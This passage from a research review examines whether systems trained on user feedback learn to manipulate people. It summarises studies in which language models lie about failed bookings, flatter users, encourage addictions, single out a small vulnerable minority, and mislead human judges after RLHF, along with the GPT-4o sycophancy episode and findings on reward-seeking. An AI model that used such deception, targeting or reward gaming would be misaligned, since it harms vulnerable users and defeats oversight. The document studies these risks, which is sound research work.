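| Political-questions | 4 | 1 | Asks a question that reveals their politics | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Williams and colleagues point out that the model might not have discovered harmful strategies. Before training, it behaved well almost everywhere, except in some action-advice conversations, and the replies that would score highest were often the ones its safety training discouraged. It also explored only by random sampling. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. The same happened with other safety-trained models. A simpler method that only imitates the best conversations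 gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably.

They suggest that KTO may be good at detecting how subtle changes in harmless replies raise the rating. A slightly more approving reply earns a slightly better rating, so the model can reach outright encouragement in small steps, the language-model counterpart of gradual influence.

The researchers tried to block the behaviour by having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In therapy-talk and political-questions the filter worked fairly well, leaving mostly harmless or borderline conversations, but the model could still end up producing harmful replies consistently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, a forum post about the work, raises the possibility that the model extrapolated. If slightly worse replies consistently score above slightly better ones, a model may infer that much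 worse replies would score higher still. That would weaken Turner's premise that reward strengthens only what a learner has tried, since the model would have generalised to behaviour that earned no reward in training.

In the booking-assistance task, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by telling someone worried about subtitles at a film festival that watching several subtitled films could be tiring. The filter blocked one tactic but left the incentive behind it in place, and a similar tactic was available. Mixing in safety data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

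The simulated users are the weakest part of the evidence. The rating model's instructions created the incentive to manipulate, as the designs of several recommender simulations did. In three of the four settings, Llama-3-8B-Instruct played both the user and the chatbot, which may have made the simulated users easier to please than real people. The booking tool always failed, and users who took harmful advice always enjoyed the result. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that these features are unrealistic and say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, rather than estimate how often it would.

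### Targeting a small minority

Most people seeking help with an addiction would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy-talk users into a "gameable" group, who rewarded approval of their habit, and a group who rewarded sound advice. The chatbot saw notes that described each gameable user as gullible or dependent on the therapist, and each of the others as independent.

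When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage their habits, while it treated the other 98% much as it had before training. The harm to gameable users hardly depended on how rare they were. The researchers argue that the number of such users in the data matters more than their share, and 2% of a service with 100 million users would be two million people.

Further experiments made half the users gameable and tested how the model recognised them. It learned even faster when the only clue was a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the safety-trained model more careful. With no notes and only faint clues in the first message, the model struggled to tell the groups apart in one turn but managed it in two. When the first messages were identical, it had to identify gameable users during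 the conversation and made more mistakes. In this setting, 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with others. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender also had to learn about users as it interacted with them, testing their leaning before polarising them.

The 2025 conference version is more cautious about the 2% result, noting that whether a model learns to target people depends partly on how easy they are to identify. It also gives the models' scores, before and after training, on three standard benchmarks where higher scores are worse.

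| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-talk, with safety data mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking-assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Action-advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political-questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

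The model that targeted 2% of users looks no worse than the original model, and the one trained with safety data looks much better, although it still encouraged harmful habits. An average over all users, or a test that lacks the cue, can therefore miss a learned strategy.

### Tactics that pay at once and tactics that change the user first

Most of this behaviour is not user tampering. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the model writes one reply and gets one rating, so a myopic learner would behave the same way. The lie about a booking is also rewarded immediately, because the user can't see the error. Carroll notes in a talk, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, that every booking user is therefore gameable. Williams and colleagues call what they observed "feedback gaming" rather than "tampering", which they think fits deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in preferences.

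Action-advice comes closest to tampering. The user asks, for instance, whether to skip a dose of medication. After the chatbot's first reply, GPT-4o-mini estimates the probability that the user will go ahead, and the simulation uses that probability to decide at random whether they do. A user who goes ahead reports a good experience and tends to rate the next reply more highly. Training scored each conversation by its average rating over both replies, so it could reward the first reply for raising the rating of the second. The model learned to leave out the risks, which greatly increased the share of users who took the harmful action.

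Here the learner gains by first changing something about the user. This would probably count as exploitation under Kasirzadeh and Evans's Definition 2, since training would have rewarded the nudge less without its effect on the later rating. But this strategy is much easier to discover than the one in the partisan user's case, because the reward arrives one step later and the model doesn't clearly give up anything to get it. An undecided user may also like being told to go ahead. Retraining on only the first rating would show how much of the nudging depended on the second.

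Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to their method and expect longer horizons to cause more harm with better methods. So far, their experiments show language models quickly finding tactics that are rewarded within a reply or two, but include no example of a longer plan to change a user.

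### Evidence with real people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training a language model affects the people who judge its output. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually train a reward model to imitate human ratings and then train the language model to score well on it. In one task, the language model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Wen and colleagues used two reward models for this task, one specific to it and one based on general human preferences. In the other task, the language model wrote programs. They rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests.

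Thirty-five people then judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. After training, the models were barely more accurate, but the judges approved their work more often.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs judged correct, before | Wrong outputs judged correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
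| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models defended wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the judges wrote.

Williams and colleagues cited these results in support of their own simulations. Carroll later examined the code behind the results with Aaryan Chandna and Lukas Fluri, and they described serious flaws in a blog post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models were never given the passage that a question was about, so they could reward only arguments that sounded right. The language model was given a passage cut so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. About a third of the programming problems were also cut off.

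Chandna and colleagues repeated the question-answering experiment with the general reward model, but supplied the full passages, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. They argue that the original model learned to persuade because it could not learn to answer correctly. This can't be the whole explanation, because the exploitation also disappeared when they cut the passages again but kept their other changes. They did not repeat the human study or retrain on the programming task.

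The replies in Wen and colleagues' study misled the judges, which shows that training against a poor reward can produce replies that fool people who had no part in the training. The study is a bad guide to how often ordinary training does this. The repeat of the study also suggests that a model is most likely to learn persuasion when honest replies can't increase its reward.

The clearest case in a deployed product is an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, which OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.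 It also thinks user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model without the new signal, so it is unknown how much the signal contributed.

After training, the company also used feedback from users to decide whether to launch the model. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and the standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and launched the model because of the positive signals from users. It began to withdraw the update three days after the rollout was complete.

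Agreeable replies earn a thumbs-up immediately, so this episode also required no plan to change users. In its first post about it, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should make flattery less rewarding if people tire of it. But a longer horizon also creates an incentive to make users easier to satisfy, which short-term ratings do not create.

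### Acting on beliefs about what earns reward

A language model may also choose a strategy because of what it believes about the reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, where the grader is whatever scores the model's outputs. To measure this, they trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader preferred finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other said the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

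The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 24% of the time when they said that it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The late version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to do so, but it would mostly stop if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

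This matters for discovery because the documents contained no rewards. Unlike a tabular learner, a reward-seeking model can change its behaviour based only on text about what its grader likes. If users are the graders, the model could in principle apply what it has learned about persuasion from text to a new user. Højmark and colleagues did not test this. Their graders scored tasks, and they measured changes in the model's behaviour but not in users.

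The result may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports finding no such effect when the same method was tried on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL* offers one possible reason why runs could differ. In the toy model it analyses, reward-seeking becomes dominant when training covers a sufficiently diverse set of tasks, even if it is rare at the start, because working out what the grader rewards helps in every task, while a narrower trick helps in only some.

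A learner can exploit its reward without having a concept of reward. Alexander Meinke, one of the researchers behind the o3 experiments, gives the example in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) of a program that learned to spin a boat in circles to collect points in a racing game. The program had no such concept, and neither does a Q-learner that polarises the partisan user.

### What carries over to recommenders

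Training on user feedback amplifies existing behavior in the same way whether a system writes replies or picks videos. A recommender learns to show more of whatever correlates with clicks, starting from its current rate of showing it. But pretraining on human text gives a language model some tendency to flatter and persuade before anyone rewards it, while a conventional recommender starts with the behavior of an earlier system or with random choices, neither of which contains any knowledge of persuasion.

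The recommender doesn't need that knowledge for tactics that get immediate clicks, because people have already made the content. A catalogue of a million videos is likely to include some that flatter, frighten or encourage a bad habit, and a click predictor only has to learn which users click on them. The nearest equivalent of the therapy-talk result is a recommender that learns to show betting videos to people with a gambling problem. It could do this while optimizing only for the next click, so any worsening of the addiction would be a side effect.

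Targeting of vulnerable users should carry over to recommenders especially well. Few chatbot users rate a reply, but a recommender receives a signal for every item it shows, and it often has years of history on each person. In the experiment with favourite colours, an arbitrary feature was enough to single out the vulnerable users, and a long click history contains many such features.

Multi-step strategies are harder for a recommender to find than for a language model, which can put an entire argument, fitted to the reader, into one reply that training can then reward as a single action. A recommender has to build the same influence from separate items that other people made for other purposes. If the user changes only after seeing seven items, the recommender can't compose one item that has the same effect as all seven. A language model would lose much of this advantage if influencing the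 user took many conversations, a case that Williams and colleagues did not test.

A recommender built around a language model might learn from text that people become more partisan after seeing hostile content and act on it, which a conventional recommender cannot do. It could then try strategies that would take too many user sessions to find by chance.

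## What deployed recommenders optimise, try and learn from

Most recommenders in use have no knowledge of persuasion. People often argue that these systems would also rarely find a tampering strategy by trial and error, because they optimise only for the near future, seldom try recommendations that seem bad, and learn from logs of what earlier systems showed. Engineers at YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest and Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with about 400 million daily users, have published enough detail to check each premise. Companies tend to publish their successes, so these papers are better evidence of what is possible than of what is typical.

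### How far ahead they look

Ie, Jain and colleagues wrote in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) that most practical recommenders estimate only a user's immediate response. On YouTube's homepage, for example, candidate generators picked a few hundred videos from about 100 million, and a ranking network ordered them by predicted immediate engagement and some other factors. Such a system can change users only through incidental drift, or because an outer loop selects for the change.

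YouTube's engineers tried longer horizons in both parts of this pipeline. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, trained one of the candidate generators with REINFORCE and credited each video with the rewards of the following 4 to 10 hours. Ie and colleagues kept the ranker's network and inputs but trained it to predict engagement with a video plus the value of the user's next visit to the homepage. Their method, SARSA, resembles Q-learning but estimates the next step's value from the action the current policy takes there instead of the best available action.

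*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes a deep Q-network that decides whether Facebook sends or drops each notification. The network receives a reward for the person's later activity and a penalty for every notification it sends. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner trained at Kuaishou to shorten the time until users next open the app. It discounts each further visit by a factor of 0.95, which gives it a horizon of about 20 visits.

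Two more recent systems show that the type of algorithm doesn't reliably indicate how far ahead a recommender optimises. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a Kuaishou model that generates the identifier of the next video piece by piece, much as a language model generates text. Kuaishou trains it with reinforcement learning, but the reward is a score that another network computes from the user's likely immediate responses to that one video. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest system that uses ordinary supervised prediction, but one of its prediction targets is the discounted sum of saves, downloads and screenshots over the rest of the session.

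| System | Reward | Horizon | What the learner chooses | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube candidate generator, 2018 | Clicks and viewing | 4–10 hours | Videos, from millions | Viewing time +0.85%, from a better correction for logged data |
| YouTube ranker, 2019 | Engagement | Undisclosed number of days | Order of a few hundred videos | Significantly more engagement |
| Facebook notifications, 2018 | Activity, minus a cost per notification | Discounted future activity | Send or drop | "Significant improvement" |
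| Kuaishou retention, 2023 | Short time until the next visit | About 20 visits | Eight ranking weights | App openings +0.45%, daily users +0.2% |
| Kuaishou OneRec, 2025 | Predicted immediate responses | One video | Videos, from billions | Time in app +0.54% and +1.24% in two versions of the app |
| Pinterest home feed, 2026 | Later saves, downloads and screenshots | Rest of the session | Order of posts | Sessions with meaningful activity +0.36%, weekly users +0.1% |

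In 2025, OneRec handled about a quarter of requests in Kuaishou's main feeds. *OneMall* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system for the company's shopping services, where the ranking model again supplies the reward. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* notes that OneRec and a similar system learn to agree with the ranking model rather than maximise long-term reward. Any lasting change these systems cause in users is therefore incidental drift, unless an outer loop selects for it.

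The premise that recommenders optimise over a short horizon thus holds for some of the largest new systems, but not for all current ones. By July 2026, Pinterest had added rewards for users' later behaviour to its home feed, related posts, search and notifications. A 2026 account of automated tuning at YouTube describes the watch-page ranker as a deep reinforcement learning model.

Whether a horizon is long enough for tampering depends on how quickly users change. A horizon of 4 to 10 hours covers the whole strategy if the partisan user sees all 30 recommendations in one evening, but misses the later gain if they see one a day. A learner that counted clicks with Kuaishou's discount factor of 0.95 per visit would still gain about 0.29 discounted clicks from a right-wing opening at p = 1.1.

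### Which items get the credit

The YouTube and Pinterest systems credit an item with later engagement only if the user clicked on it, which matters more for the partisan user than the systems' horizons do. Chen and colleagues leave videos with no reward out of the policy's updates because they assume users hardly notice them. Ie and colleagues train their estimates of long-term value on clicked videos, then rank each video by its probability of a click multiplied by its value if clicked. Pinterest's reward for a deeper session is zero unless the user opens the post.

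Suppose a recommender scored the opening item for the partisan user by this rule, at p = 1.1 and with left-wing items for the rest of the session. A right-wing opening leads to 12.76 later clicks on average and a left-wing opening to 11.6, so the scores are

right-wing: 0.1 × (1 + 12.76) = 1.38

left-wing: 0.4 × (1 + 11.6) = 5.04

The right-wing item actually gains 0.86 clicks, but it loses this comparison badly because the learner assigns it no credit in the 90% of cases where the user doesn't click, even though it polarises them in those cases too. Stronger influence would not help, because the item would have to lead to more than 49 clicks on the 29 remaining recommendations to win.

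Such a learner can still detect influence that works through clicks. Suppose an inflammatory left-wing video gets a click with probability 0.38 instead of 0.40, but raises the probability of later clicks from 0.40 to 0.44 if the user watches it. Its score is 0.38 × 13.76, or 5.23, so the recommender would choose it, giving up a little engagement now for more later. The rule still makes the learner show such videos less often than would maximise engagement. Showing one would increase total engagement if its click probability were above 0.185, but the learner would show it only above 0.366.

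Facebook's learner doesn't have this blind spot, because it credits both sending and dropping a notification with whatever follows. Kuaishou's retention learner also credits its actions regardless of clicks, but it can't pick a video directly. It sets eight weights, each between 0 and 4, on predictions of responses such as watch time, likes and comments, and the app shows the videos with the highest weighted totals. A video that scores lower than another on all eight predictions can't rank above it, whatever the weights. The learner could therefore show left-leaning users hostile content only if that content scored higher than the alternatives on at least one prediction, perhaps comments.

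### How much they explore

The simplest way to explore is to show a random item a fixed share of the time. Chen and colleagues call this "not viable" at YouTube because it would probably produce inappropriate recommendations. Their system instead retrieves the videos the policy rates most probable, shows the top few, and fills the remaining places by sampling from the rest of these according to their probabilities.

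Adding this sampling to an unchanged model did not significantly change viewing time. To test whether the resulting data were useful, the researchers then divided users into groups of 90%, 5% and 5%. The first two groups got the policy's top choices, and the third got sampled recommendations. One model learned from the first two groups and the other from the first and third, so both had the same amount of data. The model whose data included sampled recommendations raised viewing time by 0.07%, and YouTube went on to use sampling for everyone.

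The sampling had no measurable downside, which undercuts the usual reason for thinking that companies explore little. Discovering gradual influence also takes very little exploration. Suppose only 5% of users get sampled recommendations, and one in 1,000 of their sessions opens with a right-wing item. A learner that needs 155 such openings would get them after 3.1 million sessions with partisan users, which is not many for a site with about a billion users. But YouTube's method samples only from videos that the policy already rates highly. If none of those videos is right-wing, the learner never gets such an opening, however many users there are.

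Kuaishou's retention learner explores more. It draws its ranking weights from a normal distribution around the values its policy selects, and it receives a bonus when a user's behaviour history is unfamiliar. To measure unfamiliarity, Cai and colleagues train one network to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed. The bonus is the size of the imitation error, which is largest on histories unlike those in the training data. This rewards the learner for bringing users into states it has rarely seen, though Cai and colleagues do not report how much the bonus contributed to their results.

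Facebook also adds some exploration to its notification decisions. Because there are only two actions, the system will try both in most common situations even at a low exploration rate. Kuaishou has shown users randomly chosen videos, and *KuaiRand* (2022) is a public dataset built from their responses.

OneRec searches widely without involving users. For 1% of the users in its training data, it generates 512 videos each and scores them with the reward model. Raising the number from 128 to 512 increased time spent in the app, but raising it further to 2,048 did not. This kind of search can find videos that the reward model scores highly, but it can't reveal how a video changes people, because nobody watches the videos during the search.

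A learner can also benefit from variety in its data that nobody introduced for that purpose. YouTube runs several candidate generators, and Chen and colleagues' model learns from the recommendations of all of them. Even if each generator always makes the same choice for a given user, different generators make different choices, so the combined log resembles that of a single policy choosing at random among them.

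### What logs can teach

Engineers use off-policy correction to keep a policy-gradient learner from copying the policy that produced its log. The correction multiplies each example by an *importance weight*, the probability that the new policy would take the logged action divided by the probability that the old policy took it. If the old policy showed the partisan user right-wing items 1% of the time and the new policy would show them 50% of the time, each logged right-wing item counts 50 times.

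When Chen and colleagues added such weights to YouTube's generator, it nominated nearly three times as many videos from outside the old model's top ranks. Users watched 0.53% more videos, but total viewing time did not change significantly. A later refinement raised viewing time by 0.85%. It takes into account that YouTube shows many videos at once, so the generator doesn't have to put nearly all the probability on one.

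Correcting exactly for a whole strategy requires multiplying the weights of all its steps. If a new policy always opens with seven right-wing items, and the old policy had a 1% chance of showing such an item at each step, each step has a weight of 100 and the product is 10¹⁴. A single lucky session like this would outweigh the rest of the log. Chen and colleagues therefore keep only the current step's weight and cap it at about 20. Raising the cap to about 148 reduced viewing time by 0.52%, possibly because the policy began to favour a few actions that had earned high rewards by chance.

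With only one weight, the learner judges each item by what happened afterwards under the old policies. It could still find gradual influence, because a competent old policy follows a stray right-wing item with left-wing ones. A learner that credited unclicked items could detect the gain and lengthen the run of right-wing items each time it retrained. YouTube's generator trained continuously on data less than a day old, so it could go through many such rounds in a month. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* keeps the weights of several steps and estimates a higher session reward than with one weight, but only in offline tests.

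Weighting cannot correct for an action that the old policies never took. A neural network will still produce a value for it, and that value may be wildly wrong. Gauci and colleagues give this "extrapolation error" as a reason to retrain Facebook's model every day on data it has generated itself. In their test, the model initially performed as well as the system it was replacing, then outperformed it as its own data accumulated. These errors also matter for tampering because they work as a kind of exploration. If a network overrates an item that the old policies never showed, the recommender may show it, and the next day's log will contain the result.

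To avoid the mistakes, engineers can make the learner *pessimistic* about actions that are rare in the log. Conservative Q-learning does this by adding a penalty to the usual squared error:

α × ( log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_logged) )

The sum is over all actions available in state s. Training lowers the penalty by reducing the values of actions in general and raising the value of the logged action, and α sets how strongly. A very pessimistic recommender would never open with an item that earlier systems had not shown.

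Without enough real data, a recommender can learn to exploit flaws in its reward, which is known as reward hacking. When OneRec learned from videos generated by its current version instead of an older one, the reward it was maximising rose by 5.6%, but the improvement in time spent in the app only went from 1.51% to 1.56%. The OneRec report attributes this to slight reward hacking. A recommender could similarly exploit flaws in predictions of how users will change.

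### Influence assembled from fragments

A learner may still find a strategy that is missing from its log if the log contains the strategy's parts. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) tested this with people in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players share a kitchen and fetch ingredients, cook soup, put it on a plate and deliver it.

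They recorded 20 games between pairs of people who were only trying to deliver soup, and five in which one player had a secret extra task of moving ingredients to the counters. Each game lasted 1,200 steps. They then changed the scoring so that a soup earned double in one kitchen if the learner's human partner delivered it, and in another if it contained only tomatoes. A partner playing by the old scoring would do badly under the new one, so the learner could gain by changing its partner's behaviour.

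Hong and colleagues trained a model with conservative Q-learning on these recordings alone. They compared it with a model that imitated all the recorded players, one that imitated only the ten best games, and one that had practised in a simulator against copies of itself. Ten people then played with the trained models, for a total of 30 games of 400 steps with each model in each kitchen. The Q-learning model scored higher than the other three under both the original and the new scoring.

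In the first kitchen, it learned to put a plate on the counter near its partner and walk away. In one game, the partner dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. Hong and colleagues checked that nobody in the recordings had used this tactic. But some players had put down a plate after picking it up by mistake, and others had picked up a plate that happened to be nearby. Q-learning can join two such fragments because the first ends in the state where the second begins. It passes the value of a delivered soup back to the state with the plate on the counter, and from there to the act of putting the plate down.

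A second experiment provides better evidence that the learner succeeded by changing its partner's behaviour. In this experiment, the learner also estimated its partner's current plan from their recent moves. It learned to block the way to the onions until the partner went for tomatoes, and then return to its own work. It beat the other methods with human partners, but all the methods did about equally well with a scripted partner that always fetched onions, so its advantage depended on having a partner who could change. Blocking may not have been a new tactic, because one player in each recorded game knew about the tomato bonus and had a reason to try it. The first experiment had no scripted partner for comparison. Its human-and-learner pairs did score more at the end of a game than at the start, but part of that rise may be because the first soup takes time to cook.

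Applied to recommenders, the plate result weakens the claim that a learner can value a strategy only if it appears in the log. Suppose the partisan user's tastes change only after seven right-wing items, and no earlier recommender showed anyone more than four. The log may also show other readers going from four to seven by looking up articles themselves, then clicking more on left-wing items. A Q-learner that counts right-wing items from any source could combine the two stages into a strategy of recommending all seven, which no recommender had tried. Its estimate of that strategy's value could be wrong, because people who seek out opposing articles may react to them differently from people who don't.

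Real recommendation is also harder than the kitchen game because the game shows everything except the partner's plan, and the partner has a reason to cooperate, since both players want to deliver soup. Hong and colleagues say that recommenders with the wrong objective already waste users' time and cause polarisation, but their experiment does not test this.

### Whether long horizons pay because users change

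The success of long-horizon training is also an argument against the claim that production systems rarely tamper. Suppose a platform gains from such training because it improves the later state of its users, for example by giving them new interests or a habit of coming back. Its learner can then already find actions that lower immediate reward but raise later reward by changing the user. As with the astronomy videos, it could find harmful actions of this kind in the same way.

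Before training, one of Facebook's tools checks whether any state feature both depends on the system's actions and helps predict reward. If none does, a bandit is enough. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also notes that reinforcement learning adds nothing when no feature helps predict the next state. The check looks for almost the same path, from action through state to reward, that creates an instrumental control incentive in Everitt and colleagues' diagrams. But a feature can meet both conditions without describing any change in the person, as the number of notifications already sent that day might.

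The argument therefore depends on where the reported gains come from, and several don't come from changes in users. Chen and colleagues gave both versions of their recommender the same reward and horizon, so their 0.85% gain came from using logged data better. Facebook's notification model compares what people do after a notification with what they would do without one. A click predictor doesn't make this comparison, and may waste notifications on people who were about to visit anyway. Avoiding that waste would raise activity per notification even if nobody's tastes or habits changed.

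Ie and colleagues made the fairest live comparison of shorter- and longer-horizon rankers, since both rankers had the same network and inputs. Over three weeks, users with the longer-horizon ranker had more engaging sessions. The gain comes from counting later engagement, but a ranker can increase later engagement without changing users. It might favour videos that lead to a page of good related ones, or videos that reveal a taste it can then serve.

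Cai and colleagues' live test compares their learner with a black-box search over ranking weights, so the 0.45% gain in app openings reflects many differences between the two methods. They isolated the effect of a longer horizon only in a simulator built from the KuaiRand logs. Simulated users returned after 2.001 days on average when a basic version of the learner counted only the current visit, and after 1.961 days when it also counted later visits. That difference is just over a quarter of the full method's advantage over the black-box search.

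In the live test, the gap in app openings kept growing for about 100 days. Users slowly forming a habit would produce this pattern, but so would a learner that was still improving, which is how Cai and colleagues explain it. The size of the gains does not show which explanation is right either. *KuaiFormer* (2024) reports that a new model for retrieving candidate videos raised watch time on Kuaishou by 0.13% to 0.41%, and the company called this one of its most significant retrieval experiments of the year. Better prediction of what people already like can produce gains of the same order as long-horizon training.

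Pinterest comes closest to deliberately investing in users' future activity. One of its rewards gives double weight to examples in which someone engages with a post unlike anything in their established interests. In a live test, the share of weekly users active in two or more areas of interest rose by 0.18%, and the number of sessions with meaningful activity rose by 0.1%. But Wang and colleagues chose which behaviours to reward, after screening hundreds of kinds for signs that a user would become more active. The model had to predict when people would take up something new, but it didn't have to discover whether new interests lead to more activity. The evidence behind the choice is also partly correlational. People who have longer sessions come back a few hours sooner, but they may simply like the site more.

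The same study shows how easily people can misjudge such a change. Pinterest first penalised posts that users closed within a second, and its overall home-feed figures improved. Longer measurement showed that less active users were engaging less and returning less often. The engineers then set a shorter threshold for these users, after which the trends were positive for both groups.

Even if a learner finds good investments by itself, harmful ones may be harder to find, because polarising users is harder than keeping them from getting bored. Finding an easy investment shows only that the learner can look as far ahead, and give up as much immediate reward, as that investment required. However, a learner needs no more foresight to cause harmful changes through popular items, such as a growing taste for inflammatory videos, than to cause harmless ones.

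A better test would follow Google's ad experiments, which treated both groups identically at the end. A platform could give one group of users a long-horizon recommender and another a myopic one for several months, then switch both groups to the same recommender and measure whether the difference in engagement persisted. None of the live tests described in these papers included this final phase.

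## Whether influence on real users is strong enough to learn from

A learner with a long horizon can discover a tampering strategy only if recommendations change real people enough to affect its reward. Zach Freitas-Groff, whose 2021 blog post questions Russell's claim about existing algorithms, argues that they probably don't. The argument has three premises:

- It is hard to change people in ways that make them more predictable, so today's algorithms could gain little by doing so.
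- People's behaviour is noisy enough to swamp such a small gain.
- Showing people what they already like produces a much larger gain, which would swamp it too.

Tampering would add clicks even for a recommender that already shows the partisan user only left-wing items, so the point about existing tastes proves less than it seems to. If recommendations had no influence, that user would click 6 times in a session of random items and 12 times in a session of left-wing ones. At a polarisation factor of 1.03, the best tampering strategy adds only 0.11 clicks to those 12. The gain from serving existing tastes is more than 50 times as large, but a recommender that shows only left-wing items already has it.

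While a model still predicts users' existing tastes inaccurately, improving those predictions matters more than tampering. Raising the partisan user's click rate on left-wing items from 0.40 to 0.41 by choosing better items would add 0.3 clicks per session, nearly three times what tampering adds at p = 1.03. Engineers therefore have good reason to work on item selection first, though a learner could later gain from tampering as well.

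The other two premises are empirical, and Freitas-Groff offers no measurements for them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a similar complaint about the opposing side in 2021, after reviewing widely read arguments that recommenders are addictive or create filter bubbles. Shah thought many of the supposed problems predated recommenders. A commenter replied that there was an obvious reason for concern, since companies spend billions on reinforcement learning agents that keep people on their platforms. Shah answered that this was enough to raise the hypothesis but not to conclude it was probably true. On a question this complicated, Shah considered an armchair theory "only slightly better than a monkey throwing darts" and wanted randomised trials and observational studies instead. By that standard, Freitas-Groff's estimate of how hard people are to change is no better supported than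 Russell's.

### Scale, time and vulnerable users

Large platforms have enough users to average out noise, which is one reply to Freitas-Groff, but scale doesn't remove bias. If an older recommender showed hostile articles mainly to people who were already becoming more partisan, the articles would look more influential than they are, even with a billion logged sessions. To avoid this, the learner needs some randomness in what it shows, or a good record of why the older system made its choices.

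Another reply is that small effects accumulate. Philine Widmer, who worked on an experiment with users of X, describes its effects on opinion as small, at 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, but adds that they emerged in seven weeks, whereas people have used algorithmic feeds for years (PsyPost, *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right*, 2026). The effects may not keep growing at that rate. At 0.12 standard deviations every seven weeks, people would move by about 0.9 standard deviations in a year, which seems implausible for a whole population. In Google's experiments with search ads, users' willingness to click levelled off.

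Accumulation also makes influence more harmful without necessarily making it easier to learn. Kuaishou used a discount factor of 0.95 per visit. At that rate, if someone opens an app three times a day, a reward seven weeks away counts for about 0.05% as much as an immediate one. A change that increases reward only after seven weeks would therefore have almost no effect on what the learner learns, although an outer loop with long enough tests might still detect it.

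A few people may be much easier to influence than the rest. Paul's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* quotes researchers who warn that even slight amplification of extreme content can do damage across YouTube's huge user base. A vulnerable minority can also make influence easier to discover, if the learner can recognise its members. Suppose an item raises the next click probability from 0.40 to 0.44 for 1% of users and has no effect on the others. A learner that can't tell the groups apart sees an average rise to 0.4004, which takes about 23.5 million observations per arm to detect. If it can recognise the vulnerable users, it needs only 2,400 observations of them, which it would find among 240,000 users. The language model that learned to encourage harmful habits in 2% of its simulated users had a cue that let it recognise them.

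### Field experiments on feeds and attitudes

Researchers have now run several of the randomised trials that Shah wanted. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) describes one of the experiments academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested YouTube videos and recommendations on a site that resembled YouTube. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid people to use a particular feed on X, and Milli and colleagues audited how the platform ranked tweets when it was still called Twitter.

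| Platform | Participants | Duration | What the researchers compared | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2020 | 23,377 | Election period | Usual feed, and one with about a third less content from like-minded sources | None measurable on eight measures |
| YouTube-like site, 2021–2024 | 8,883 in four experiments | 23 minutes on average | Balanced and slanted recommendations, or steady and increasingly extreme videos | Mostly none |
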